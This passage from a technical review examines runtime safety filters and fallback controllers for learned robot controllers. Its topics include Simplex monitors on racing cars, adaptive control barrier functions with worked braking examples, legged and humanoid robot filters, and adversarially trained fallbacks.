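The team tested four learned controllers. Two imitated a path-following program, one from camera images and the other from nine LiDAR readings. The other two were a neural network and a linear rule, trained by reinforcement learning with the SAC algorithm and the ARS algorithm respectively. All four had learned to drive at 1 m/s on an empty track. In simulation, the team also placed six cones at random positions on the track.

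The table gives the percentage of time each learned controller was in control. The figures for the real car are from the runs with the 25 ms limit, on a track without cones.

| Learned controller | Speed (m/s) | Simulation with cones | Simulation without cones | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera imitation | 0.5 | 78 | 94 | 12 |
| | 1.0 | 54 | 79 | 10 |
| | 1.5 | 38 | 53 | – |
| LiDAR imitation | 0.5 | 83 | 99 | 24 |
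| | 1.0 | 61 | 95 | 14 |
| | 1.5 | 33 | 44 | – |
| SAC | 0.5 | 43 | 50 | 26 |
| | 1.0 | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| | 1.5 | 9 | 9 | – |
| ARS | 0.5 | 67 | 69 | 21 |
| | 1.0 | 46 | 50 | 24 |
| | 1.5 | 27 | 31 | – |

The car collided in 93 of the 1,440 simulated episodes, even with the monitor and the fallback. The two imitation controllers at 1.5 m/s accounted for 53 of these collisions. They collided in about 22% of their episodes at that speed, compared with about 3% of all other episodes. SAC's low share instead came from its training, which rewarded fast laps, so it cut corners aggressively and the monitor kept intervening.

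The real car's 80 runs without a collision are weak evidence that the monitor works. The learned controllers were in control for only 9% to 26% of the time, so the gap follower did most of the driving. Most of the laboratory track was less than 1 m wide, while the simulated track was at least 2 m wide. On such a narrow track, a path predicted by holding the steering angle fixed for a full second nearly always hits a wall. The team also never drove the real car at 1.5 m/s, the speed at which most of the simulated collisions had happened.

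### Prediction, switch and fallback

A system like this can fail in three places, and a collision count alone does not show which one was responsible.

The prediction can be wrong because it relies on a model without sideways slip, a stored map of walls and cones, and an estimate of the car's position. A reflected ray cannot make a gap appear in a mapped wall, but an error in the position estimate shifts the car relative to everything on the map. The calculation could also finish late because the car's computer ran ordinary Linux, which doesn't guarantee deadlines. On the real car, the monitor overran a 10 ms limit in up to 1.7% of its checks and a 25 ms limit in less than 0.1%.

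Even a correct prediction can trigger the switch too late. Musau and colleagues check whether the current command leads to a collision within one second. Unlike Sha's monitor, they don't check whether the fallback could still recover, so a car can pass when it is already moving too fast for the fallback to prevent a collision. They chose 1.0 s because the real car could stop in that time from speeds below 1.5 m/s, but the simulator modeled friction differently and needed a longer horizon. Lengthening the horizon eliminated the imitation controllers' collisions at 1.5 m/s, so the gap follower could apparently have avoided them by taking over sooner.

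The fallback itself can also crash the car. Nobody had verified the gap follower, which the team chose because it was simple and good at avoiding obstacles. Gap followers usually steer toward the widest opening in a LiDAR scan. In the corridor that Ivanov and colleagues used, a reflective wall could have looked like that opening.

### Certified fallbacks and injected faults

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) covers both the switch to a fallback controller and the fallback itself. The wheeled robot it describes is meant for parcel delivery on sidewalks and must stay within 1 m of its planned path. Its two fallbacks are the same path-following controller with different settings. Before the robot drives, a computer calculates the sideways offsets and headings from which each fallback can provably return to the path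 without exceeding the 1 m limit. It does this separately for different ranges of path curvature, because a position that is recoverable on a left-hand bend may not be on a right-hand one.

While the robot drives, the monitor predicts the state that each proposed command would lead to. It accepts the command if at least one of the two fallbacks could recover from that state for every curvature the robot may meet during the recovery. If neither could, the fallback that passed this check for the previous command takes over. In the model, that fallback can always recover, because the robot is now in the state for which it passed the check.

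The robot stayed within its limit when the team injected faults. On real hardware, the system also protected the robot from a controller trained by imitation learning. A decision took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, less than a tenth of the control period.

The certificate assumes that the robot reaches its commanded speed and turning rate instantly, a simplification much like the truck's. Predicting one control step ahead was enough in a simulation with the same equations, but the monitor had to predict further ahead in a more realistic simulator that included dynamics missing from the model. Jäger and colleagues found the necessary prediction horizon in that simulator, and their hardware tests suggest that it was about right. So the proof covers the fallbacks' recovery in the model, while the allowance for model mismatch comes from testing. The monitor also relies on a correct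 estimate of the curvature of the path ahead.

On their inverted pendulum, Nesti and colleagues left out the prediction. Their monitor calculates an instability index from the current angles and speeds. The index is below 1 inside the estimated recoverable region, and the fallback takes over as soon as the pendulum leaves that region. The neural network regains control when the index drops below 0.1. When the team gave the pendulum a hard push, the network drove it toward instability, the fallback steadied it, and the network then resumed control.

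In principle, one bad command could carry the pendulum past the point of recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing against this would require predicting one step ahead. They omitted the prediction because computing time was short and their estimate of the recoverable region was much smaller than the real one. To check that estimate, they varied the model's parameters by 5% and simulated the fallback from points along the edge of the estimated region. The fallback recovered the pendulum every time, although they note that such sampling cannot prove that it always will.

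The timing margin was smaller. Over 10,000 samples, the slowest cycle took 3.976 ms of the 4 ms available, including the network's calculation and communication in both directions. The monitor therefore also checks whether the network's output is fresh, so that the fallback can take over when the output is late.

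## Cars on changing road surfaces and filters that update their model

The monitors on the small racing cars used the same model of the car for a whole drive. A fixed model is harder to justify on a public road, where a car can pass from asphalt to snow within a few meters and its tires then respond differently to the same command. *SL1-Simplex* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2020) proposes a Simplex architecture whose fallback controller adapts to the surface and can learn a new model of the car while driving. Sha, a co-author, helped invent Simplex.

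The fallback controls only the car's speed in a straight line. It has to bring the car to a target speed without letting the wheels slip too much. Slip is |v − rω|, the difference between the car's speed v and the speed rω of the wheel's rim, where r is the wheel's radius and ω its angular speed. In the model, the friction torque on the tire is proportional to slip, with a constant k for each surface, plus an unknown error.

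The fallback stores a model for each type of road surface that engineers have measured beforehand, such as dry, wet, snowy or icy, and uses the car's sensors to select one. An L1 adaptive controller then corrects for the model's errors. It runs the model alongside the car, compares the predicted speeds with the measured ones, and treats the difference as the effect of a disturbance. It then smooths its estimate of that disturbance and subtracts a correction from the command.

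If no stored model fits, the fallback learns a new one from the last few seconds of data. From one sample to the next, the two speeds x = (ω, v) follow

x(q+1) = A x(q) + B u + noise,

where A and B are unknown. The fallback holds the command u constant during this time. Subtracting the equation for one step from the equation for another then removes B u, which leaves A as the only unknown. Once the method has fitted A to many such pairs, it calculates B from what remains. A formula gives the number of samples needed for a chosen accuracy and confidence.

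The fallback takes over from the performance controller if the estimated disturbance exceeds its bound, or if the speeds reach the edge of the certified region and are moving outward. It uses the learned model only if the sensors also report a surface for which it has no stored model. If the sensors misidentify snow as grass, the fallback keeps the stored grass model, however badly it fits.

### Tests on grass and snow

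Mao and colleagues tested the fallback alone, with no performance controller for it to take over from, on AutoRally, a testbed based on a one-fifth-scale truck. The tests were apparently simulated, because the paper lists "simulation vehicle parameters" taken from measurements of the physical truck. The paper reports no repeated runs and leaves tests with a full-size car to future work.

In the first test, the truck had to reach 15 m/s on grass with at most 5 m/s of slip. The fallback used a model learned from 3 s of data. With the adaptive correction, the truck reached its target speed and all four wheels stayed within the slip limit, but it lost control when the same model was used without the correction.

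In the second test, the car drove from dirt over grass onto snow, for which the fallback had no model. The target speed was 12 m/s on dirt and 10 m/s on grass, and dropped to 1 m/s when the snow was 7 m away. The fallback learned a model from the first 2 s on the snow and then raised the target to 3.9 m/s. Slip stayed within its limits throughout. An earlier version, which had the adaptive correction but could not learn a new model, failed on the snow.

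The correction and the learned model were each necessary in one of the tests, but the learned model was not very precise. Mao and colleagues chose the amount of snow data to give 70% confidence that the matrix norm of the error in A was at most 0.9. This limit of 0.9 is larger than the magnitude of either learned coefficient describing how the wheel's speed changes (0.24 and −0.52). The adaptive controller has to compensate for the remaining error, and its guarantee assumes a bound on that error.

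The snow test also relied on advance warning. The truck could slow down before it reached the snow because Mao and colleagues assume that the sensors detect every surface accurately. Learning runs constantly in the background, but it cannot produce a model of snow before the truck has driven on snow. Until the new model is ready, the fallback keeps its last command, because a command calculated from the wrong model would be unreliable. During this two-second wait, the truck travels 2 m at 1 m/s and would travel 20 m at 10 m/s.

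Sha and Hovakimyan have since worked on verifiable perception. The safety layer in *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) checks for obstacles ahead but not for ice on the road.

### A condition for every remaining model

SL1-Simplex learns one model that fits the data well. A more cautious filter keeps every model that the data have not ruled out, and permits only actions that are safe under all of them. Suppose that the plant follows

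dx/dt = f(x) + F(x)θ + g(x)u + w,

where θ is a vector of unknown constants, such as a drag coefficient, and the disturbance w is never larger than w̄. The designer starts with a set Θ₀ that certainly contains θ. At each step t, the filter subtracts the known terms f + gu from the measured rate of change. The remainder y_t must equal F(x_t)θ up to an error of w̄, so the filter discards all values of θ for which it does not:

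Θ_{t+1} = Θ_t ∩ {θ : ‖y_t − F(x_t)θ‖ ≤ w̄}.

This method is called set-membership identification. The filter then requires the CBF condition for every θ left in the set:

∇h · (f + Fθ + gu) − ‖∇h‖w̄ ≥ −α(h) for all θ in Θ_t.

The left side is linear in θ, so if the set is a box or another polytope, the filter only has to check its corners. If θ is constant and both Θ₀ and w̄ are correct, no measurement can remove the true value. The set never grows, so new data can only relax the condition.

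Taylor and Ames introduced adaptive CBFs in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2019). Their condition held for every value of the unknown parameters θ in a given set but, like early barrier functions, did not let the plant approach the boundary of the safe set. Lopez, Slotine and How relaxed this restriction in *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2020) and added set-membership identification, so that the permitted region expands as the uncertainty shrinks. *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Control Systems with Uncertainty* (Cohen, Belta and Tron, 2022) also allowed for problems such as weak brakes, where the unknown parameters are in g, the term that determines how strongly the plant responds to a command.

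### Learning how well the brakes work

Suppose the car from the first section decelerates at b times the commanded rate, and the highest command is 8 m/s². Its barrier function is then

h = d − v²/(16b).

The designers know only that b is at least 0.5, so the filter has to use a braking deceleration of 4 m/s². At that deceleration, the car needs 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 m to stop from 20 m/s.

Now the car brakes fully once and measures a deceleration of 5 m/s², accurate to within 0.5 m/s². This narrows b to between 4.5/8 and 5.5/8, or 0.56 to 0.69. The filter can now plan for 4.5 m/s², which shortens the stopping distance to 44.4 m. If the true value is 5 m/s², the car needs 40 m, so the measurement removes a little over half of the unnecessary margin.

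Then the car reaches an ice patch where full braking gives only 2.4 m/s² (b = 0.3). It now needs 83.3 m to stop, so the 44.4 m certificate is false. The original 50 m certificate is also false, because it assumed b ≥ 0.5. The table shows what happens if a plain switching fallback brakes fully at either distance.

| Actual full braking | Distance needed | Impact speed, fixed bound (50 m) | Impact speed, learned bound (44.4 m) |
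|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² (b = 0.625) | 40 m | 0 | 0 |
| 4 m/s² (b = 0.5) | 50 m | 0 | 6.7 m/s |
| 2.4 m/s² (b = 0.3) | 83.3 m | 12.6 m/s | 13.7 m/s |

On the ice, learning makes a bad crash slightly worse. The middle row is a stronger argument against learning, because the designers had allowed for a surface with b = 0.5, and the car would have stopped in time if it had not learned from a better surface.

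### What the measurements miss

Everyday driving would rarely provide a measurement as useful as that full stop. If the car commands only 1 m/s², an error of 0.5 m/s² leaves b uncertain by 0.5 in either direction, so the measurement adds nothing to what the designers already knew. Even if the car commands 4 m/s², it would measure 2.5 m/s² and could conclude only that b lies between 0.5 and 0.75, so the filter would still have to plan for 50 m. Repeating the measurement helps if the error varies, but not if the sensor has a constant offset.

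Persistent excitation is motion varied enough to reveal the parameters. Liu, Alan and colleagues (2025) mention in *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* that a controller can create it by adding noise to its commands. For a car, this would mean braking hard for no visible reason, which is unpleasant for passengers and dangerous with traffic close behind.

The assumed formula can also be wrong. Worn brakes might weaken every command in proportion, as b does, but the slippery road in the first section capped braking at 5 m/s². If the car commands 4 m/s² on that road, it measures 4 m/s², accurate to within 0.5 m/s², and the filter calculates that b is at least 0.875. It then plans for braking at 7 m/s² and a stopping distance of 28.6 m, but the car needs 40 m and would hit the obstacle at 10.7 m/s. The error comes entirely from the formula, since the measurement was accurate.

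Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy (2025) note in *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* that set-membership identification applies only to constant parameters and is hard to extend to changing ones. It permanently discards parameter values, including some that may become correct later. The Gaussian process on the quadrotor did not have this restriction, and its estimated bound could widen again.

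A large change at least produces a contradiction. Full braking on the ice would give a range for b of about 0.24 to 0.36, which does not overlap with 0.56 to 0.69. No value of b fits both ranges, so one of the assumptions must be false, and the filter can raise an alarm. Set-membership identification can therefore also detect false assumptions, but here the alarm comes only when the car is already braking on the ice.

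A smaller change may not trigger an alarm. If b drops to 0.54 and the deceleration measured in the next full stop is 4.5 m/s², which is within the permitted error, the remaining range for b is 0.56 to 0.63. This range is narrower than before and excludes the true value.

### Filtering a reference model

Even if its parameters are constant, a plant can leave its safe set while an adaptive controller is still adjusting. *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (Autenrieb, Fisher and Annaswamy, 2026) addresses this by applying the safety filter to a reference model instead of the plant. The reference model is a simulated system with known equations that behaves the way the designers want the plant to. The filter chooses a safe command r for the reference model, and an adaptive controller makes the plant follow that model.

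The reference model can be safe while the plant is not, so the filter needs a margin for the tracking error e, the difference between their states. It requires the reference model to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh + c₁‖e‖ + c₂‖x‖ + c₃‖r‖,

where x is the plant's state and γ plays the same role as k in the car example. The c₁ term covers the current tracking error, and the other two limit how fast that error can grow. The constants c₂ and c₃ depend on bounds for the controller's parameter errors, which the designer has to know in advance. The method also assumes constant parameters, including a constant but unknown effectiveness for each actuator.

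As adaptation brings the plant closer to the reference model, ‖e‖ shrinks, which reduces the margin and makes the filter less restrictive. The margin doesn't disappear even when tracking is perfect, because the constants in its other two terms come from the fixed bounds.

Autenrieb and colleagues simulated a quadrotor flying around a sphere with constant errors in its dynamics and actuator effectiveness. With a standard CBF filter, it collided with the sphere, whether the filter acted on the plant or on the reference model. An adaptive CBF and a robust adaptive CBF both prevented the collision, but the flight path oscillated. Autenrieb and colleagues attribute the oscillation to a conflict between the adaptive controller, which steered toward the original path, and the adaptive filter, which kept changing the command. With their own filter, the quadrotor avoided the sphere on a smoother path.

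This supports the theorem less than it may seem to. The barrier function in the simulation depends only on position, but the commands are accelerations, which change the speed first and the position only afterwards. The command therefore does not appear in dh/dt, so the condition above cannot be enforced directly.

The earlier paper by Fisher and colleagues handles such delayed effects explicitly. Its filter keeps a buffer between the reference model and the boundary of the safe set. Measured by h, this buffer is larger than the greatest possible gap between the plant and the model. If the plant's response to commands is known, the buffer shrinks to zero over time, even without persistent excitation. The controller can learn to make the plant follow the reference model on its actual path without identifying the true parameters, which avoids the problem of gentle braking. If the response to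 commands is unknown, a second version uses the reference model well inside the safe set and, near the boundary, the worst case over all possible parameters. The paper tests both versions on a simulated mass attached to a spring and damper.

An adaptive controller has a more basic limitation in an emergency stop, because it compensates for weak brakes by commanding more braking, and that command has a limit. With b = 0.625, it can command 6.4 m/s² to get 4 m/s², but to get 8 m/s² it would have to command 12.8 m/s², which is beyond the limit. Neither paper's guarantee accounts for actuator limits. A reference model for this car could safely assume no more than 4 m/s² of braking, so the stopping distance would still be 50 m. An emergency stop is also over within seconds, so a buffer that vanishes only eventually may be of little use.

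### A certificate for any estimator

Liu and colleagues apply their filter directly to the plant and separate it from the learning. Their certificate works with any estimator that supplies a set Θ_t containing the true parameters, a best guess within that set, and a limit on how much the guess can change in one step, so engineers can replace the estimator without designing a new filter. The certificate is also written for discrete rather than continuous time.

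At each step, the filter predicts the next state x⁺ from the best guess. Let ε be the largest possible error in that guess, given the set Θ_t. For a barrier function that does not itself depend on the parameters, the condition has the form

h(x⁺) − h(x) ≥ −α(h(x) − cε²) + L w̄ + L‖φ(x)‖ε + δ-terms.

Here L is a Lipschitz constant of h, φ(x) describes how strongly the unknown parameters affect the motion, and c is a constant chosen by the designer. The δ-terms account for the latest change in the guess. As the data narrow the set, ε falls and the margin shrinks, but the term L w̄ remains to cover the disturbance. The guarantee requires only that the set always contain the true value, even if the guess never converges to it.

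The certificate assumes that the parameters are constant, the state measurements are exact and the disturbance bound is known. It also assumes that engineers know exactly how the plant responds to a command, so it does not cover brakes of unknown strength.

The test simulated a cruise controller for a 1,650 kg car, which had to stay at least 1.8 seconds of travel plus half a meter behind the car in front (the leader). The leader's average speed and the controlled car's drag coefficient were unknown. The performance controller aimed for 30 m/s behind a leader traveling at 22 m/s, and without a filter it broke the distance limit. The adaptive filter and a fixed filter designed for the worst case both kept to the limit. According to Liu and colleagues, the fixed filter reacted later and needed stronger braking from about 7 s onward.

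The advantage was therefore a smoother ride rather than fewer violations. The drag coefficient also mattered little for safety. At 30 m/s, varying it across the whole range the designers considered possible changes the car's deceleration by less than 0.3 m/s², while the brakes can provide about 6 m/s². Learning the lead car's speed was probably more useful, but a real lead car can brake, so the learned speed can become out of date.

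### Fixed margins or learned ones

A fixed robust margin has the advantage that data collected while driving cannot reduce it. Engineers can review the bound once, and it applies in every emergency, including the first. A learned margin depends on past data, and the most important data, from hard braking on the current surface, are usually missing until an emergency begins.

Those who favor adaptation reply that a worst-case margin restricts the car on every trip. Liu and colleagues point out that uncertainty about a parameter is a lack of knowledge, so data can reduce it, unlike a random disturbance. A fixed bound can also be wrong, as b ≥ 0.5 was on the ice. With a bound that also covered the ice patch, a car traveling at 20 m/s would need 83.3 m of free road ahead, more than four seconds of travel, even on a dry summer day.

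Whether a filter should learn a parameter depends largely on how long the parameter stays constant compared with the time needed to learn it. A truck's mass hardly changes during a trip, and every acceleration provides information about it, so there is a good case for learning it. Brakes that fade as they heat up are harder to handle, but the filter could widen its range for b between measurements as fast as the brakes can fade. This doesn't work for ice, because grip can drop from one meter to the next. Where there may be ice, a filter can use what it has learned only if something else, such as a camera or a temperature sensor, reliably triggers a return to the worst-case assumption before the car reaches the patch.

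## Legged robots with learned fallback controllers

Adaptive filters need equations of motion in which only a few numbers are unknown. Walking robots are much harder to describe with such equations. A common model of a four-legged robot has 36 state variables for the motion of the body and its 12 joints. The equations also change whenever a foot touches or leaves the ground, and four feet allow 16 combinations of contacts.

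The reachability game from the quadrotor experiments can't be solved exactly for a four-legged robot. With 50 grid points per variable, the grid would have about 10⁶¹ points. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *MAGICS*, put the practical limit of grid-based methods at five or six state variables. The model also can't be split into independent parts, as the ten-state quadrotor model was, because all four legs push on the same body.

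Instead, engineers either certify a much simpler model and add a margin for the difference between it and the robot, or train the fallback in simulation against an adversary designed to make it fail.

### Certifying a simpler model

A reduced-order CBF filter treats the legged robot as a point that moves at exactly the commanded velocity, and uses the distance to the nearest obstacle as the barrier function h. The filter corrects the velocity command, and a separate tracking controller converts the corrected command into joint movements.

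Compton, Cohen and Ames (2024), in *Learning for Layered Safety-Critical Control with Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, tried this on ARCHER, a robot that hops on a spring-loaded foot and controls its tilt with three flywheels. ARCHER has 16 state variables, but the filter's simple model uses only its two horizontal coordinates. This model is badly wrong about stopping, because a hopping robot cannot change its horizontal velocity in the air and a command to stop has no effect until the next landing.

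An earlier theorem guarantees safety if the error in the robot's velocity shrinks to zero, and does so faster than the filter allows h to shrink. Real robots never track a command perfectly. Compton and colleagues proved a version that tolerates a lasting error if the filter adds a margin δ to the simple model's condition:

dh/dt ≥ −αh + δ.

When h is a distance, δ must be at least as large as the persistent velocity error. Suppose both are 0.2 m/s and α is 1 per second. The filter then commands the robot to stop approaching when it is 0.2 m from the obstacle. If the robot drifts closer, the filter commands it to back away, and at h = 0 the commanded retreat of 0.2 m/s cancels the drift.

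A constant δ has to cover the worst moment of every hop. Compton and colleagues therefore let it depend on the robot's full state, and looked for the smallest value that works in each state:

1. Start with δ = 0 and simulate the complete robot for a short time into the future.
2. Find the largest amount by which the simulated robot misses the CBF condition.
3. Raise δ in proportion to this shortfall and repeat.

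On the real robot, this calculation ran only about five times a second, too slowly to follow a single hop. The team also used many parallel simulations to train a neural network that predicted δ 100 times a second. They varied the robot's center of mass in the simulations, because the real robot is very sensitive to it and nobody knew its exact position. The training penalized a margin that was too small more heavily than one that was too large.

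ARCHER then hopped through a cluttered area. It violated the distance limit several times with the plain reduced-order filter, but stayed safe for the whole trial with δ, whether δ was calculated online or predicted by the network. The network's δ rose while the robot was in the air and dropped sharply on landing, when the robot could correct its velocity again.

The theorem covers the exact δ, which accounts for the robot's entire future, but the network approximates a δ computed over a limited time in a simulator. How well the network protects the real robot therefore depends on whether the randomized simulations included a robot similar enough to the real one, and one trial through one set of obstacles is a small test of that.

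Bousias and Pappas (2026), in *Towards X-embodiment safety*, derive the margin from an explicit formula. Their transferred CBF starts with a certificate h₁ for a simple system. For each state of the complex system, it finds the best-matching state of the simple one and measures the remaining mismatch V. The new barrier function is

h₂ = h₁ − φ(V),

where φ converts the mismatch into a margin. Suppose the mismatch dies away at a rate c_V and the simple filter allows h₁ to shrink at a rate c_b. The margin then has to satisfy

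φ′(V) c_V V ≥ c_b φ(V) + r(V).

The left side is the rate at which the margin shrinks as the mismatch decays. This shrinking raises h₂, and the increase has to outweigh the decrease that the simple filter permits and also r, which bounds the effect of motions that the simple model cannot reproduce. The condition involves only functions of one variable, so it is no harder to check for a robot with 36 state variables than for one with two. Finding V is the hard part, and Bousias and Pappas name it as the main obstacle to practical use.

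They tested the method on a simulated quadrotor among spherical obstacles, using a simple model that can accelerate in any direction. The filtered path avoided the obstacles that the planned path ran through. But the simple model's state consists of the quadrotor's position and velocity, so the best match is exact, and V and the margin φ(V) are always zero. The visible clearance came from enlarging the obstacles beforehand. The simulation therefore doesn't test the new part of the method.

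The proof also has a gap because it assumes that every possible input satisfies the simple model's CBF condition, while a CBF guarantees only that some input does. For example, a level quadrotor must tilt before it can push itself sideways, even if the simple model requires an immediate sideways push.

In *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024) treat the gap between the robot and a simple model as a disturbance, as the quadrotor experiments did with wind. Their model of a Unitree Go1 quadruped takes only a forward speed and a turning rate as inputs. They treat slipping feet, modeling errors and poor tracking as an adversarial disturbance. The filter estimates a bound on this disturbance from the robot's recent motion, and a neural network predicts the value function from that bound and a LiDAR scan. Engineers can change the walking controller without retraining the filter,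 because the filter treats a controller that tracks commands less accurately as a larger disturbance. The estimate still comes from ground the robot has already crossed, so the bound can be too low when the ground suddenly changes, as with the adaptive filters that met an ice patch.

A filter that models the robot as a point on a map cannot prevent falls, however large its margin, because the model doesn't represent falling. The robot can fall even when the filter successfully steers it away from a wall.

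### A humanoid filter with a detailed model

A model of the whole body leaves a smaller gap. In *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots*, Morton, Mohnot and Pavone (2026) filtered the movements of a Unitree G1 humanoid whose learned controller imitates recorded human motion. A kinematic filter corrects the reference motion before the learned controller receives it. A dynamic filter uses the robot's masses and the forces at its feet to correct the motor torques that result from the controller's output.

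Contact with the ground is easy to model incorrectly. In one simulation, a robot had to copy a dance move in which the dancer leans much too far forward to stay upright. A filter was supposed to keep the robot's center of mass above its feet. When the filter's equations didn't account for the feet staying on the floor, the center of mass moved outside the permitted area even though the filter was active. Adding the foot contacts to the equations fixed this.

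The main test was a karate chop toward a table that the hand was not allowed to touch. In simulation, the team ran 100 trials for each combination of filter and learned controller (TWIST2 or SONIC), varying the table height and playing the motion at between half and twice its normal speed.

| Filter | Time in violation, TWIST2 | Time in violation, SONIC | Average worst violation, TWIST2 | Average worst violation, SONIC |
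|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 18.9% | 424 mm | 253 mm |
| Kinematic | 12.6% | 7.6% | 100 mm | 65 mm |
| Dynamic | 0.28% | 3.10% | 0.09 mm | 5.98 mm |
| Both | 0.05% | 0.29% | 0.02 mm | 0.25 mm |

The kinematic filter produced a safe reference, but the arm overshot it. The dynamic filter did much better because it acts last and accounts for the arm's momentum. In a single simulated chop with TWIST2, the dynamic filter alone was the least conservative option that kept the hand off the table. Adding the kinematic filter stopped the hand slightly earlier.

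On the real G1, the dynamic filter alone allowed small violations, especially during fast movement. Morton and colleagues list delays, sensor noise, unmodeled friction and inaccurate masses as differences from the simulation, where the filter's model of the robot had been exact. Using both filters had looked slightly overcautious in simulation, but on the real robot it kept the hand within its limit. This is probably because the corrected reference already ends above the table, so the dynamic filter has less to do and its errors matter less.

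The two filters are not independent protections, because both took the table's position as given and an error in it would affect both equally. The team also tested the dynamic filter only with both feet known to be on the ground, and the method does not yet account for pushes that could knock the robot over. The team does not present the method as a certificate. The filters check only one step ahead. In another simulation, a robot had to pass under a bar at head height. Bending forward and bending backward both avoided the bar and satisfied the filter, but the robot could not keep its balance while bending backward.

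### Training a fallback against an adversary

Keeping a quadruped on its feet requires the full model, which is too large for the grid computation, so designers use reinforcement learning instead. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac's method, ISAACS, trains three neural networks together. The fallback sets the joint commands. The disturbance policy is trained to make the robot fall by applying a force within a fixed bound. The safety critic replaces the value function V and estimates how close the robot will come to failure if the other two networks keep running.

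After each simulated step, the critic moves its estimate toward

(1 − γ)g + γ min(g, Q′),

where g is the robot's current distance from failure, Q′ is the critic's own estimate for the next step, and γ is slightly below 1. Because of the minimum, a fall later on lowers the value of a state in which the robot still stands upright. The fallback then changes its behavior to raise the critic's estimate, and the disturbance policy changes its behavior to lower it. Once the robot is in use, the critic serves as the monitor, and the fallback takes over when the estimated value gets too low.

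Training of this kind can cycle, with each policy losing its ability to beat the other's earlier strategies. MAGICS makes the disturbance policy learn faster than the fallback, and updates the critic to account for how both will respond. Wang and colleagues proved that the three networks then converge to a local equilibrium if they start close enough to one. At such an equilibrium, small changes to the disturbance policy would not make it more harmful, but a completely different policy might.

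A learned value function can be wrong in three ways that a designer cannot easily tell apart. The critic may overestimate how safe a state is, as the networks in LEAP-CBF could. The fallback may not have learned the best recovery. The disturbance policy may also be a weak adversary, in which case the critic can be accurate for the disturbances used in training and still greatly overestimate safety against stronger ones.

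A fallback controller can look much safer than it is when it is tested only against the disturbance it trained with. In a tournament on a simulated pendulum, each fallback had to swing the pendulum up and keep it within 10 degrees of upright while a disturbance pushed against it. A fallback from the baseline training method won 80% of its games against the disturbance it had trained with, but only 61% against the disturbance from MAGICS.

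The gameplay filter, which Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2024, relies less on the critic. Before it accepts an action, it simulates the fallback controller against the learned disturbance, starting from the state the action would lead to. If the fallback fails to keep the robot safe in the simulation, the filter rejects the action. This can catch cases where the critic overestimates safety, but it takes more computation, and the result still depends on the simulator, the length of the simulation and how effective the learned disturbance is at causing failures.

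### Tugs beyond the training bound

Wang and colleagues compared MAGICS with ISAACS on a real Unitree Go2 quadruped. They trained both fallbacks for 1.5 million steps in the same simulator, with tugs of up to 50 N. A person then pulled the robot from different directions with varying force. The robot with the MAGICS fallback stayed up for the full 25 s under tugs that peaked above 120 N. With the ISAACS fallback, it failed under tugs that peaked below 120 N.

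The paper does not report the number of trials, and it plots one force record for each fallback. A person's pulls also vary between attempts, so the two robots did not face the same test. The result favors MAGICS, but another pair of trials could have given a different result.

The robot survived more than twice the training force, but comparing peak forces may overstate its safety margin. A 120 N tug lasting 0.1 s delivers the same impulse as 50 N applied for 0.24 s, and the simulated adversary could apply 50 N for any length of time. It could also pull in the worst direction at the worst moment of each stride, which a person holding a rope is unlikely to manage. A peak of 120 N from a person may therefore be easier to withstand than 50 N from a good adversary. The effort budget in LEAP-CBF, which adds up a disturbance over time, would be a better basis for comparison.

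The test does show that the fallback was not tuned too closely to its simulator to work on a real robot. The robot coped even though its motors, the floor and the shape of the tugs all differed from the training conditions. This is useful to know about a learned controller, and no analysis of its networks could have established it.

The 25 s of testing on the real robot still don't certify the controller, because they cover only a few combinations of state and force. They don't establish safety at 50 N either, since a smaller force might bring the robot down if it came from an untested direction or while the robot was stepping off a curb. If the team had run 29 independent trials without a fall, the results would have supported a weaker claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 10% of such trials end in a fall. That claim would apply only to tugs by similar people on a similar floor, and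 a 10% risk of falling would be unacceptable in most places where a robot might work.

### When the learned model is too optimistic

MAGICS needs a simulator in which forces have physical units. For some tasks nobody can write one, so the robot instead learns a world model, a neural network that predicts the results of the robot's actions from camera images. The adversary then has no obvious quantity to act on, because the model's internal numbers don't correspond to forces or friction.

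Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, propose LUCID, a method for handling disturbances that the robot cannot observe. They tested it on a robot arm, but slippery surfaces are a problem for legged robots too. The arm had to slide a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate without dropping it or turning it over. Different kinds of tape changed the spatula's friction, and the robot could not see how slippery it was. An ordinary filter averages over the possible futures that the world model predicts, so it underestimates the risk of a bad outcome that occurs only on some surfaces.

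LUCID trains a fallback against an adversary that changes the world model's predictions. Two limits keep these changes plausible. A changed prediction must stay close to the original, by the same measure used to train the world model, and it must not describe a situation unlike anything in the training data. The researchers set both limits by conformal prediction. They record additional runs, note the largest prediction error in each, and choose a limit that nearly all of these runs stay within. A new run under the same conditions will then stay within it with a known probability.

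In a simulated car with only three state variables, this method's value functions can be checked against an exact computation. When the car's steering sometimes reversed at random, the ordinary filter classified 13% of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 4.6% for LUCID. When the car's position shifted at random instead, the figures were 34% and 6.6%. LUCID made far fewer of these errors, but any of them could cause a crash that an exact computation would have prevented.

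In a simulated task with sliding blocks, Seo and Bajcsy replayed 100 successful human demonstrations under 20 combinations of mass, friction and bounciness. Without a filter, 10 of the 100 stayed free of failures under all 20 combinations, compared with 11 with the ordinary filter and 77 with LUCID. Removing LUCID's limit on unfamiliar situations raised the number to 90, but the robot then completed the task in only 5% of the runs, compared with 34% with the limit and 33% with no filter. Without the limit, the adversary produced failures that could not happen, so the filter blocked nearly everything.

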